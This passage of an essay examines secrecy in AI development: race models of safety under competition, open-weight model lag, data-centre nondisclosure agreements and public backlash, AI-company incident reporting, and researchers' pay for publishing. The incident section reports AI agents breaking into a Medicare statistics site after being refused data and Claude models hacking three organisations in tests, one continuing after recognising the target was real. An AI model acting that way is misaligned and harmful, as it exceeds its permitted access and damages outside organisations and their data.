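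|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.1 and 0.1 | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The 70% in the first row arises because the weaker team could overtake the leader. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the weaker team could win by choosing 0.19 and scoring 1.01. The weaker team would then have only a 19% chance of success, but it would take that chance because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3. The weaker team can then draw level only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. In the second row, the leader is far enough ahead to choose complete safety and still win.

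The risk rises in a different way when each team knows only its own capability. Teams that learn they are weak cut their precautions in the hope of winning. Strong teams use some of their advantage to be safer, which brings their scores closer to those of weak teams. At this level of enmity, the possible scores cover half the range they would if no team knew any team's capability, including its own, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes twice as many potential rivals. As a result, even the strongest team takes no more care than it would if it knew nothing.

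Full information can be less dangerous than private information. With *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the average risk is 50% if neither team knows any team's capability, 78% if each team knows only its own and 67% if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities when hostility is low and skill matters little, and to keep it private when hostility or the importance of skill is higher.

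Adding competitors can raise the risk more than sharing information does. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if the teams have no information, and from 42% to 67% if they have full information. This supports Bostrom's concern that openness would bring more developers close to the front.

The model has an important limit as a guide to publication. It treats information only as knowledge of how capable the teams are, but publishing a method also makes the other teams more capable. If that cuts the leader's known advantage from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety level at an enmity (*e*) of 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.4. But Bostrom also thought openness could reduce hostility, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to put speed first. If *e* fell to 0.5 at the same time, the leader could return to a safety level of 0.8.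 In this model, sharing a method makes the winner safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 resembled the condition in which nobody knows anything, since nobody then knew how difficult AI would be or which methods would work. Developers can now compare their models with their rivals' on public tests, so no policy can easily bring that condition back.

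### When the best team can lose

The rule that the highest score always wins leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it in a model of two states competing for a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

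The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. In the earlier model, *m* is infinite.

This changes whether public or private information is more dangerous. When *m* is low, a small cut in safety hardly affects who wins, so neither state has much reason to make one. Public information is then less dangerous, because states that discover a large gap compete less and those that discover a small gap gain little from cutting safety. When *m* is high and the states are hostile, close rivals cut safety drastically and public information becomes more dangerous. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the order changes at *m* = 6, a threshold that applies only to those settings.

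Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (*m*) to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. AI has features of both. The race is decisive if more compute and better data reliably improve a known design, and much less so if progress depends on an unpredictable discovery. Telling rivals about one's abilities might therefore be safe early on and dangerous later. Bostrom took roughly the same view of openness about methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that *m* is hard to measure, so a laboratory can't easily tell which stage it has reached.

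They also considered what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by testing its own version. Each side then benefits from the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. If nobody knows either side's capabilities, both sides' precautions count equally, and enmity is 0.9, then each side chooses only 55% of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner could cause a disaster. This assumes that neither side was already completely safe. AI companies are in a similar position when several of them test and release powerful models.

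A larger lead doesn't always make a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* cites an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, in which a larger lead reduces the risk between mildly hostile rivals but increases it between very hostile ones. Secrecy that widens the lead could therefore make a race between very hostile rivals more dangerous.

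These models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they don't provide realistic probabilities for AI. Nobody has measured a real company's enmity, which the models set between 0 and 1, and real developers can negotiate, merge or change their minds partway through a race.

### How much time withholding buys

Secrecy rarely keeps a technique from others forever, so its usual benefit is delay. The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long that delay is. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, compared the two using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and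 7 points.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 150.0. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April. These scores are uncertain by several points, so it isn't clear which Kimi model first matched GPT-5.

Some of the lag has nothing to do with secrecy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. A competitor that knew all of OpenAI's methods but had a tenth of its computers might still have fallen behind. Companies also choose which models to give away. In August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8. OpenAI knew the methods behind both models, so the 9-point gap between them reflects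 what it decided to build and release.

The measured lag is too short for two other reasons. Closed models are only partly secret, because customers can use them and competitors can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an April 2026 newsletter on whether open developers can keep up with the frontier this way. A company could prevent distillation by giving nobody else access to its model. Some closed models also exist long before their release, and a lag counted from the release date would miss that time. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later, on 16 April 2025.

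How far behind open models appear also depends on the test. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which could explain the difference. But testers often run Chinese open models through other companies' servers to keep their questions private, and those servers may run the models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

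An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still score well below the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. Anyone who wanted to misuse GLM-5.2 therefore had an ability that was only a few months old, even though a company trying to lead the race still had 9 points to make up.

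A delay of some months helps limit misuse if defenders use the time. A software company can fix a known flaw in that time, but not every business can change how it approves payments. People also still get very capable open models eventually. GPT-4, the leading model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, about 26 points below the open model Kimi K2.6. CSET's review covered the open models of that earlier period and did not determine how much they would help malicious users, so it can't settle the question for the models of 2026.

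For racing, the gap between the leading companies matters more than the gap between them and open models. Epoch AI's scores for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, released by three different companies between 5 February and 5 March 2026, are all between 155.3 and 156.6. All three companies kept their weights private, but among released models this had not given any of them a clear lead, let alone the six-month lead in Bostrom's example. Their unreleased models may have been further apart.

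### Objections to developing AI in secret

Secrecy keeps outside experts from finding an AI's faults and, as Bostrom pointed out, from making it more powerful. He thought the loss to safety might be greater. Developers can find out whether an AI solves a problem by giving it the problem, but they get much less feedback about whether it would be dangerous in circumstances they haven't tried. They can therefore deceive themselves more easily about safety, so an outsider who doesn't share their hopes is more useful there. Outsiders may also care more about the public's safety than about the company's success. But Bostrom noted that openness could reduce safety for an unusually careful group, because less conscientious people could dilute its work.

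The best answer to this objection is that scrutiny can be private. A developer can let selected experts examine a model under a confidentiality agreement, and they may learn more than the public could from the weights alone. CSET points out that the weights without the training data may not be enough to explain a model's behaviour. With private scrutiny, however, the developer chooses the examiners and may be able to keep their findings quiet.

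Private scrutiny is especially important when a company uses a model internally before release. Customers can't report faults in a model they have never used, and a government may not know the model exists. Meanwhile, the company may rely on it for its own research. The company can reasonably argue that early release would expose more people to an untested system. That is a good reason to limit who can use the model, but a weak reason to hide its existence from everyone able to check it.

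Rivals may also overestimate a hidden project and speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the 1950s missile race as an example. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Khrushchev's boast contributed to the overestimate, but the Americans believed it partly because they couldn't check it.

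Secrecy about progress might have a similar effect in AI. Safe Superintelligence's competitors, for example, can only guess how far it has got. A company that revealed its progress might calm its rivals if it was far behind them, but alarm them if it was only slightly behind. The Soviet Union alarmed the United States in this way when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. The United States gave its own delayed programme higher priority and launched a satellite four months later.

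South Africa's nuclear programme is the best case for secrecy. The country assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but revealed so little that, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it provoked no race with its rivals. Complete concealment, if it works, can keep rivals from overreacting, but a half-hidden project is more likely to lead them to make exaggerated guesses. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their cases to illustrate their model, so we can't infer from them how often secrecy calms or provokes a rival.

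A leader can also use its secrets to bargain. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, the country ahead shares some discoveries if the country behind agrees not to pursue a separate, dangerous technology. To make this offer, the leader must have kept some discoveries unpublished, but it must also let its rival know that they are worth having.

Secret development could also give a few people enormous power. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that the best protection was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have a superhuman advantage. Bostrom agreed that openness would make such a monopoly less likely. Secrecy also makes a monopoly harder to resist, because voters, officials and even most of the project's staff may not know what its leaders are about to control.

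Bostrom gave two main answers. The first is that if everyone has the same algorithms, power goes to whoever owns the most computers, which may favour governments and companies that are already powerful. The second is that some technologies may make attack much easier than defence. If a cheap engineered organism could devastate the natural environment and nobody could afford to protect against it, every additional group able to make one would increase the danger. Wide distribution would then prevent a monopoly but make a catastrophe more likely.

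Even if publishing makes misuse or racing more likely, that doesn't justify hiding a project's aims, its leaders' powers or its safety plans. As well as openness about safety techniques, Bostrom favoured openness about goals and governance, which would reassure competitors and let outsiders supervise the project. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which would help society prepare but could also encourage rivals to race. If openness about capabilities led a government to take over the project, someone worried about concentrated power would have to decide whether that government was more trustworthy than the company.

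## Does keeping quiet avoid a public backlash?

Some projects hide their aims because they fear public opposition, as Yudkowsky did in 2000 when he hoped to keep the Singularity out of politics. The argument for silence is that people can't oppose a project they don't know about. If they learn about it, they may come to oppose it, and their opposition may lead to protests, new laws or refused permits, which may stop the project or slow it down.

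A secret AGI project that avoided opposition in this way would leave no public record, so the argument is hard to test. Data centres, where companies train and run AI models, offer indirect evidence. American developers have hidden many of them from neighbours during planning, and reporters and researchers have since obtained some of the secrecy agreements. The comparison is imperfect because neighbours object to noise, water use and electricity bills as well as to AI.

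### Data centres under code names

The usual tool for secrecy is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reported that the agreements often cover a site's size and its demand for energy and water. Two counties supplied copies that didn't name the company.

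Developers also use code names. Meta's data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota, appeared in early planning documents as "Project Bigfoot". A state senator told Route Fifty (2025) that a Meta employee attended public meetings and wrote to officials as "Ken Confidential". Inside Climate News' *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records* describes an agreement that barred officials from naming the developer.

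Even officials who sign an NDA may not know which company is behind the project. Annie Harala, a county commissioner in Minnesota, signed one for a project in Hermantown without knowing that the company was Google. She later called this "a breach of trust" with her community and supported a ban, according to FOX 9's *'It was really a breach of trust'*.

Residents often had little time to respond. In Pine Island, a Minnesota community of nearly 4,000 people, officials began discussing another Google project, "Project Skyway", with the developer in late 2023. Residents found out in September 2025 and the city approved it four months later, in January 2026, according to a resident quoted in the Minnesota House's *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities*.

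Applied Digital is building a $3.6 billion data centre on 300 acres in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Some residents complained that they learned about it too late to halt construction. At least five state senators, the local tax assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs, according to WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026). A beekeeper who worried about his bills and the local environment asked why he couldn't get more information.

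### What happened when people found out

Neighbours eventually notice a large building site. In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, Saxena (2026) quotes Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, calling such a project the "worst kept secret ever" because the workers tell the whole town. But a developer may need secrecy only until it has a deal. According to The Texas Tribune, officials at Crusoe, which is building a data centre in Abilene, Texas, said local outreach typically begins after a developer has secured the land and started on contractors and financing.

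Developers have good reason to expect opposition. A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026 found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community, up from 65% in March, according to The Indian Express article *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*. The newspaper also reported that local opposition had stopped or delayed projects. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, counted more than 100 proposals across the country to temporarily ban construction.

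Local governments have also passed many more rules on data centres since 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, of which two passed in 2024, six in 2025 and 33 in 2026. The collection is not exhaustive, but the increase is too large to dismiss. In Ohio alone, Saxena counted at least 14 municipalities with bans or restrictions.

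All three steps in the argument for silence are therefore plausible. The developers in Boyce and Pine Island also got what they needed from secrecy, since one project is under construction and the other has the city's approval. Meta is building in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, another city where officials signed an NDA, according to WPR. These cases can't show how often secrecy works, because reporters can't investigate a site that a developer abandons before anyone hears of it.

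Secrecy can help one developer while making the next project harder. McDonald said NDAs had become "the curse word" of the industry, and residents now ask at public meetings whether their officials have signed one. A company that builds in only one town can ignore the resulting distrust, but one that wants to build in fifty has to deal with the distrust it created in the earlier towns.

This may be why some of the largest builders changed their policy. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, and Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November. They were also under political pressure. Amazon's announcement came a day after a senior congressman asked it and three other companies for copies of their agreements, according to Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026).

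Amazon will not revisit agreements it has already made, and the three companies' pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. Saxena found that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relied on two confidentiality agreements its partners had signed with a state agency.

State governments disagree about how much secrecy to allow:

- **Pennsylvania:** in August 2026 the governor barred agencies under his authority from signing NDAs with data centre developers.
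- **New Jersey:** the state Senate passed a bill against agreements that keep data centre plans out of public review, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026).
- **Minnesota:** a House committee approved limits on local NDAs in March 2026, after amendments that the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* described as narrowing the bill.
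- **Florida:** a law signed in May 2026 lets cities and counties keep proposals secret for up to 12 months, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026). Lawmakers had removed a ban on NDAs after pressure from business groups, the Miami Herald reported.

Opponents of a data centre can therefore lose locally and still change the rules for later projects.

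### Would an early announcement have helped?

Testing whether secrecy itself increases opposition would require comparing similar projects, some announced early and others late. No one seems to have done this, and it would be difficult because developers may be most secretive where they expect trouble, and those projects would meet more opposition even if announced early.

Wisconsin comes closest to offering a comparison between secret and open projects. Of seven major data centre projects pending there, together worth more than $57 billion, four involved NDAs and three did not. But the three without NDAs were not open projects either. In DeForest, officials worked on a $12 billion proposal for months before announcing it, and residents are fighting it. Port Washington had no NDA for its $15 billion project, yet opponents began an effort to remove the mayor, according to Construction Owners.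 Avoiding an NDA therefore doesn't guarantee local support.

West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana secured a data centre without NDAs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*, parish president Kenny Havard said that officials should discuss land sales and tax incentives in the open and that an NDA was necessary only for a company's proprietary information. The case shows that developers don't always require an NDA, but one parish is not enough evidence that openness reduces opposition.

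Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said her agency's work "just doesn't happen" without NDAs, because companies won't share their plans if officials might publish them. By this reasoning, an NDA makes a company more open with officials, even though it keeps the public uninformed.

Developers have reasons for secrecy besides fear of a backlash. The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce argued, in a letter quoted in FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*, that landowners can raise their prices if they learn that a rich company needs their plots. Competing developers might also buy the land first. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data centre operators, adds that secrecy can help a developer get better subsidies or play one location off against another. This gives the developer an advantage over the public, who pay for the subsidies.

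Most of these reasons weaken once the developer owns the land. A company may still want to protect a tenant's name or an engineering design, but rising land prices no longer explain why it hides how much water the site will use. If it withholds such figures until the council has voted, residents can reasonably suspect that it wants to avoid their objections.

### Panic and justified objections

Developers sometimes fear that people will panic about harmless plans. Garman argued that data centres use far less water than a typical golf course and that it was misleading to blame them for higher electricity prices. Tom's Guide reported that a large data centre can use as much as 5 million gallons of water a day. Both may be right about different buildings, since water use depends on a building's size and cooling system, and some systems recirculate the same coolant.

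Residents can't tell which description fits the proposed building unless they have figures for that site. If their fears are unfounded, the figures would calm them, and keeping quiet leaves the rumours unanswered. CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* reports that a CBS News/YouGov poll found that unfamiliarity with data centres contributed to Americans' unease about having one nearby. Lawyers cited by the firm Pillsbury warn that long secrecy can produce rumours and distrust.

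If the objection is justified, silence takes away residents' chance to act on it. If they knew that the data centre would raise their bills, they might still accept it for the tax revenue, or they might refuse. Deanna Noël of the consumer group Public Citizen told Spotlight PA (2026) that an official who signs an NDA becomes accountable to the company instead of the voters. Danny McCormick, a state representative whose Louisiana district will contain an Amazon data centre, learned of it only from the announcement. According to Type Investigations (2026), he told the Gulf States Newsroom that officials don't want "the little people" to know about such plans until afterwards.

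Temporary silence is easiest to justify when a company is considering ten sites and will reject nine. Announcing all ten would needlessly alarm nine towns. This justifies secrecy while the company is choosing, but residents of the chosen town should have enough time to examine the plan before their council makes a binding decision.

### When an AI company delays bad news

An AI company can also keep quiet after its system has harmed someone. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent broke in after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had read aggregate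 statistics and internal file names, but the company found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff didn't notice the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

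On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Its review covered billions of test and training runs, which helps to explain why it took until August to find the incident, but not why the company waited another four weeks to tell the agency. It could have reported the break-in at once and sent the details later. This doesn't prove that OpenAI waited because it feared a backlash.

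The delay gave Australian politicians a second complaint, which OpenAI could have avoided by reporting the breach sooner. Albanese called the breach itself unacceptable, but he also objected that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it and had used a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. His deputy, Richard Marles, considered the effects "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

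The Australian government also waited, announcing the breach two weeks after OpenAI's email, and its staff worried that the company might publish first. Albanese made the announcement during a visit to New York, where he also urged the United Nations to rein in AI, so journalists asked about the timing, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. The government may have needed the time to investigate, as OpenAI said it did.

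The strongest evidence that silence can avoid a backlash came from Kwon. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Complete silence might therefore have spared the company the hearing, but it would also have left the agency unaware of a security flaw in its website that a criminal could use.

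Silence becomes riskier as the number of incidents grows, because a company can be fairly safe from discovery in each case and still expect someone to find out. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If it had told none of them, and each had an illustrative 2% chance of discovering the truth independently, the chance that all 100 would remain unaware would be 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13%.

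Anthropic reported its incidents much faster. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and on 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

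| | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-in | June 2026 | April 2026 |
| Company identified it | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Company told those affected | 10 September | 27 July, though it couldn't reach one of the three |
| Public learned | 24 September, from the prime minister | 30 July, from the company |
| Models obtained | Aggregate statistics and file names | Login credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data |

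OpenAI took at least 29 days to report what it had found, and Anthropic took three. Anthropic's incidents exposed more sensitive material, yet no comparable hearing appears to have followed. Faster reporting may have helped, but the cases differ in other ways. Medicare is a trusted public institution, while Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had attacked. Anthropic also benefited from going second, because OpenAI had already taken much of the criticism for letting models escape from tests.

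The causes also differed. The OpenAI agent worked around a website's refusal to give it data. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. This is Anthropic's own explanation, and the company had an interest in presenting the incidents as an operational failure. One of the models kept attacking after identifying its target as real.

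Anthropic still faced some criticism despite its prompt disclosure. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* predicted that the news would strengthen the US government's push to control AI security risks. But when Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney inquiry that his company would have informed the government within days, the July disclosure gave his audience some reason to believe him.

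### What polls show about trust

In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, almost three quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Australia, a JWS Research survey in August found that 44% of people saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while most of the rest were conflicted. The Australian survey was done before Albanese announced the Medicare breach, so the breach can't explain the result.

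These polls measure attitudes at one time, so they can't show whether a disclosure raises or lowers trust. Opposition to data centres rose between March and September, but the rise had too many possible causes to attribute it to secrecy. An experiment could test the effect of disclosure by describing the same breach to three groups. One group would read that the company reported it within days, another that the company waited two months, and the third that a journalist uncovered it. A company's own report might reduce trust compared with no news, but by less than a later exposure would.

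### Which projects can avoid opposition by staying quiet

Silence is most likely to prevent opposition when a project is small and affects few outsiders. The team of twenty with a new training method disturbs no neighbours and needs no building permit. As long as it only runs small trials, the public has little reason to object, and keeping quiet doesn't take an important decision away from anyone.

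Keeping quiet about a data centre mostly postpones opposition. The delay can be long enough to get one building approved, but the developer may face the same anger in the next town, or the anger may lead to laws that bind the whole industry. A company that keeps quiet about harm it has caused may avoid a backlash entirely if nobody finds out, but if somebody does, it has to answer for the concealment as well as the harm.

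A project trying to build AGI would probably pass through all these situations as it grew. It could start as quietly as the team of twenty, then need large buildings, and later run systems capable of harming outsiders. If it revealed its aims only when it was nearly finished, people everywhere could complain, as residents did in Boyce, that they had learned of it too late to stop it. Some of their fears might be mistaken, but the project's leaders would have given them no chance to find out which.

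## Does secrecy cost a project its researchers?

A project that keeps quiet to avoid opposition is also harder for job applicants to find, and the researchers it hires have to give up publishing. When MIRI closed its research to the public in 2018, it expected hiring to become harder. In a 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, gave recruitment as a reason for sharing research. Economists had already measured how much extra pay scientists want for giving up publishing. Most want some, a sizeable minority want none, and those who rate their own ability highest want the most.

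### What researchers get from publishing

A researcher who publishes gains a reputation among other specialists and a record that later employers can read. Publication also brings criticism that may improve the work. Some researchers believe knowledge should be public.

Researchers' reasons for wanting to publish matter to an employer because it can replace some benefits of publishing more easily than others. Sauermann and Roach surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists for *The Price of Silence* and found that these reasons helped predict how much extra pay the scientists would require to stop publishing, even among those who cared about publishing equally. A secretive company can offer more money now to a researcher who mainly wants better job offers later, but it has nothing comparable for one who wants other scientists to use the results. Researchers who mainly want recognition might accept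 a patent instead, since other scientists increasingly respect patents.

A company that allows publishing may save less on wages than it expects. Sauermann and Roach pointed out that scientists who accept lower pay to build a reputation may later use that reputation to ask for a raise or leave.

### How papers help employers find people

Employers also use papers to decide whom to approach. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists. Three years after finishing their PhDs, 5% of 2005 graduates worked at one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM), compared with 11% of 2020 graduates. Each additional AI paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of starting at one of these firms.

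That link could have arisen even if no employer read the papers, because people who want to work at Google may also be the ones who write about AI. To separate the two explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Among papers with middling scores, some were accepted and others of about the same quality were rejected. The researchers studied about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. They compared how the careers of accepted and rejected authors changed, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in their scores, education and earlier jobs.

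Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points in the first year after the conference and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, whom employers know least about, and acceptance also made them 10 points more likely to join a conference sponsor within three years. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its method can't rule out every difference between accepted and rejected authors, but comparing authors with similar scores gives much stronger evidence than the raw correlation.

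A secret project can use other people's papers to choose whom to hire, but it has no papers of its own to attract applicants. A doctoral student who admires a published method can look up who wrote it and apply to work with them, but can't find a secret team this way because its methods are unpublished.

The same visibility helps competitors recruit the project's staff. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people working in industry outside the six firms were 1.5 percentage points more likely to move to one of the six the year after publishing an AI paper, about double the usual rate. A small company that forbids publishing may therefore keep people it would otherwise lose, partly because other employers find them harder to judge. But a candidate who understands this may ask for more money before joining.

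Papers are also an imperfect guide to who will do well in a company. The draft paper *Not All That Glitters is Gold* (Boudou, 2025) uses wages and publication records to estimate how productive American PhDs in science and engineering would be in universities and in industry. The correlation between the two was only 0.28. Someone in the more productive half in academia had a 62% chance of being in the more productive half in industry, compared with 50% by chance. The people in the data graduated between 1970 and 2013 and came from many fields, so the figure for today's AI researchers may differ. Still, a secretive company that tests candidates on its own problems could find good people whom its competitors overlook for having published little.

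### Do scientists accept lower pay in order to publish?

Comparing salaries at companies that allow publishing with salaries at companies that don't can misstate the value of publishing, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom.

Suppose Ana is an outstanding biologist and Ben an average one. A company that allows publishing offers Ana $150,000, and one that forbids it offers her $170,000. Ben is offered $90,000 for a job where he can publish and $100,000 for one where he can't. If Ana takes the open job and Ben the closed one, Ana earns 50% more than Ben, even though she gave up $20,000 to publish and he would have had to give up $10,000.

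Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, dealt with this by comparing job offers to the same person. He collected the offers from postdoctoral biologists, who often received several before accepting a job. Each biologist's ability was the same whichever offer they took, so it couldn't explain why their offers differed. Jobs with more room for science paid less, and this also held among jobs outside universities. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person, as the example of Ana and Ben would suggest.

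Stern found that companies that let their scientists publish pay them less, which is evidence against the idea that openness mainly makes companies richer. Letting staff publish might give a company access to the work of outside scientists, and it could then afford to pay its own staff more. But if companies do gain in this way, the gain isn't large enough to offset the lower pay that scientists accept.

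His method has limits. A job that allows publishing may also offer more freedom to choose problems or more pleasant colleagues, and biologists may accept part of the discount in pay for those reasons. Biologists who receive several offers are probably more sought after than average. A biologist who accepts lower pay at an ordinary company may also behave differently from an AI researcher who has been offered a share in a start-up.

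### How much preferences differ

Researchers differ widely in how much they value publishing, so an average doesn't show whether a company could fill its posts with people who don't mind secrecy. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates to choose between hypothetical jobs. According to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015), the median candidate wanted 18% more salary to accept a job without publishing, all else being equal, while 24% wanted nothing extra. Among the candidates most likely to look for research jobs in industry, more than a third would have given up publishing for no extra salary. Some candidates would not give it up for virtually any salary.

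People who cared about recognition or contributing to society asked for more, and people who cared about money asked for less. An earlier survey, *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about open science than those who preferred universities, and more about salary and access to resources. A secretive employer with good pay and plenty of computers therefore appeals to many of the people who were already inclined to work in industry.

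Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who studied at leading universities, wanted a larger pay premium to give up publishing. They also expected higher salaries when publishing was allowed, so a company that allows it avoids the premium but still can't expect to hire them cheaply. In their survey of life scientists, Sauermann and Roach concluded that a company could keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who care little about publishing, but that these people might be less able on average.

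That conclusion may be too pessimistic about the people willing to work in secret. Confidence and a famous university are rough measures of ability, and they may predict success in academic research better than success in a company. Boudou's draft found that the people who would be most productive in industry needed a smaller premium to work there. If this is also true of AI, a secretive company might lose some impressive academics without losing many of the people it needs. The risk is greater for a company that depends on new scientific ideas, because the skill it needs is closer to skill at academic research.

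Hypothetical choices can also mislead, because a student who says that no salary would be enough may change their mind when a real offer arrives. The survey is useful mainly because it shows how people differ, which Stern's comparison could not show.

Many AI researchers have moved to the large companies even though they publish less there. Five years after such a move, according to Miserocchi and colleagues, researchers published about 57% fewer papers than if they had followed the same path as those who took tenure-track university jobs. Their AI papers fell by about 46% and their other papers by about 65%, but they produced more of the most-cited AI papers. Some may have cared little about publishing, while others may have cared a great deal but accepted money or computing power in exchange. The study recorded where people went and what they published, so it can't show what they would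 have wanted in return for publishing nothing.

### Bargaining over what to publish

A company and a researcher can also agree to partial disclosure. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models a negotiation in which they agree on a wage, how much to publish, and whether to take out a patent.

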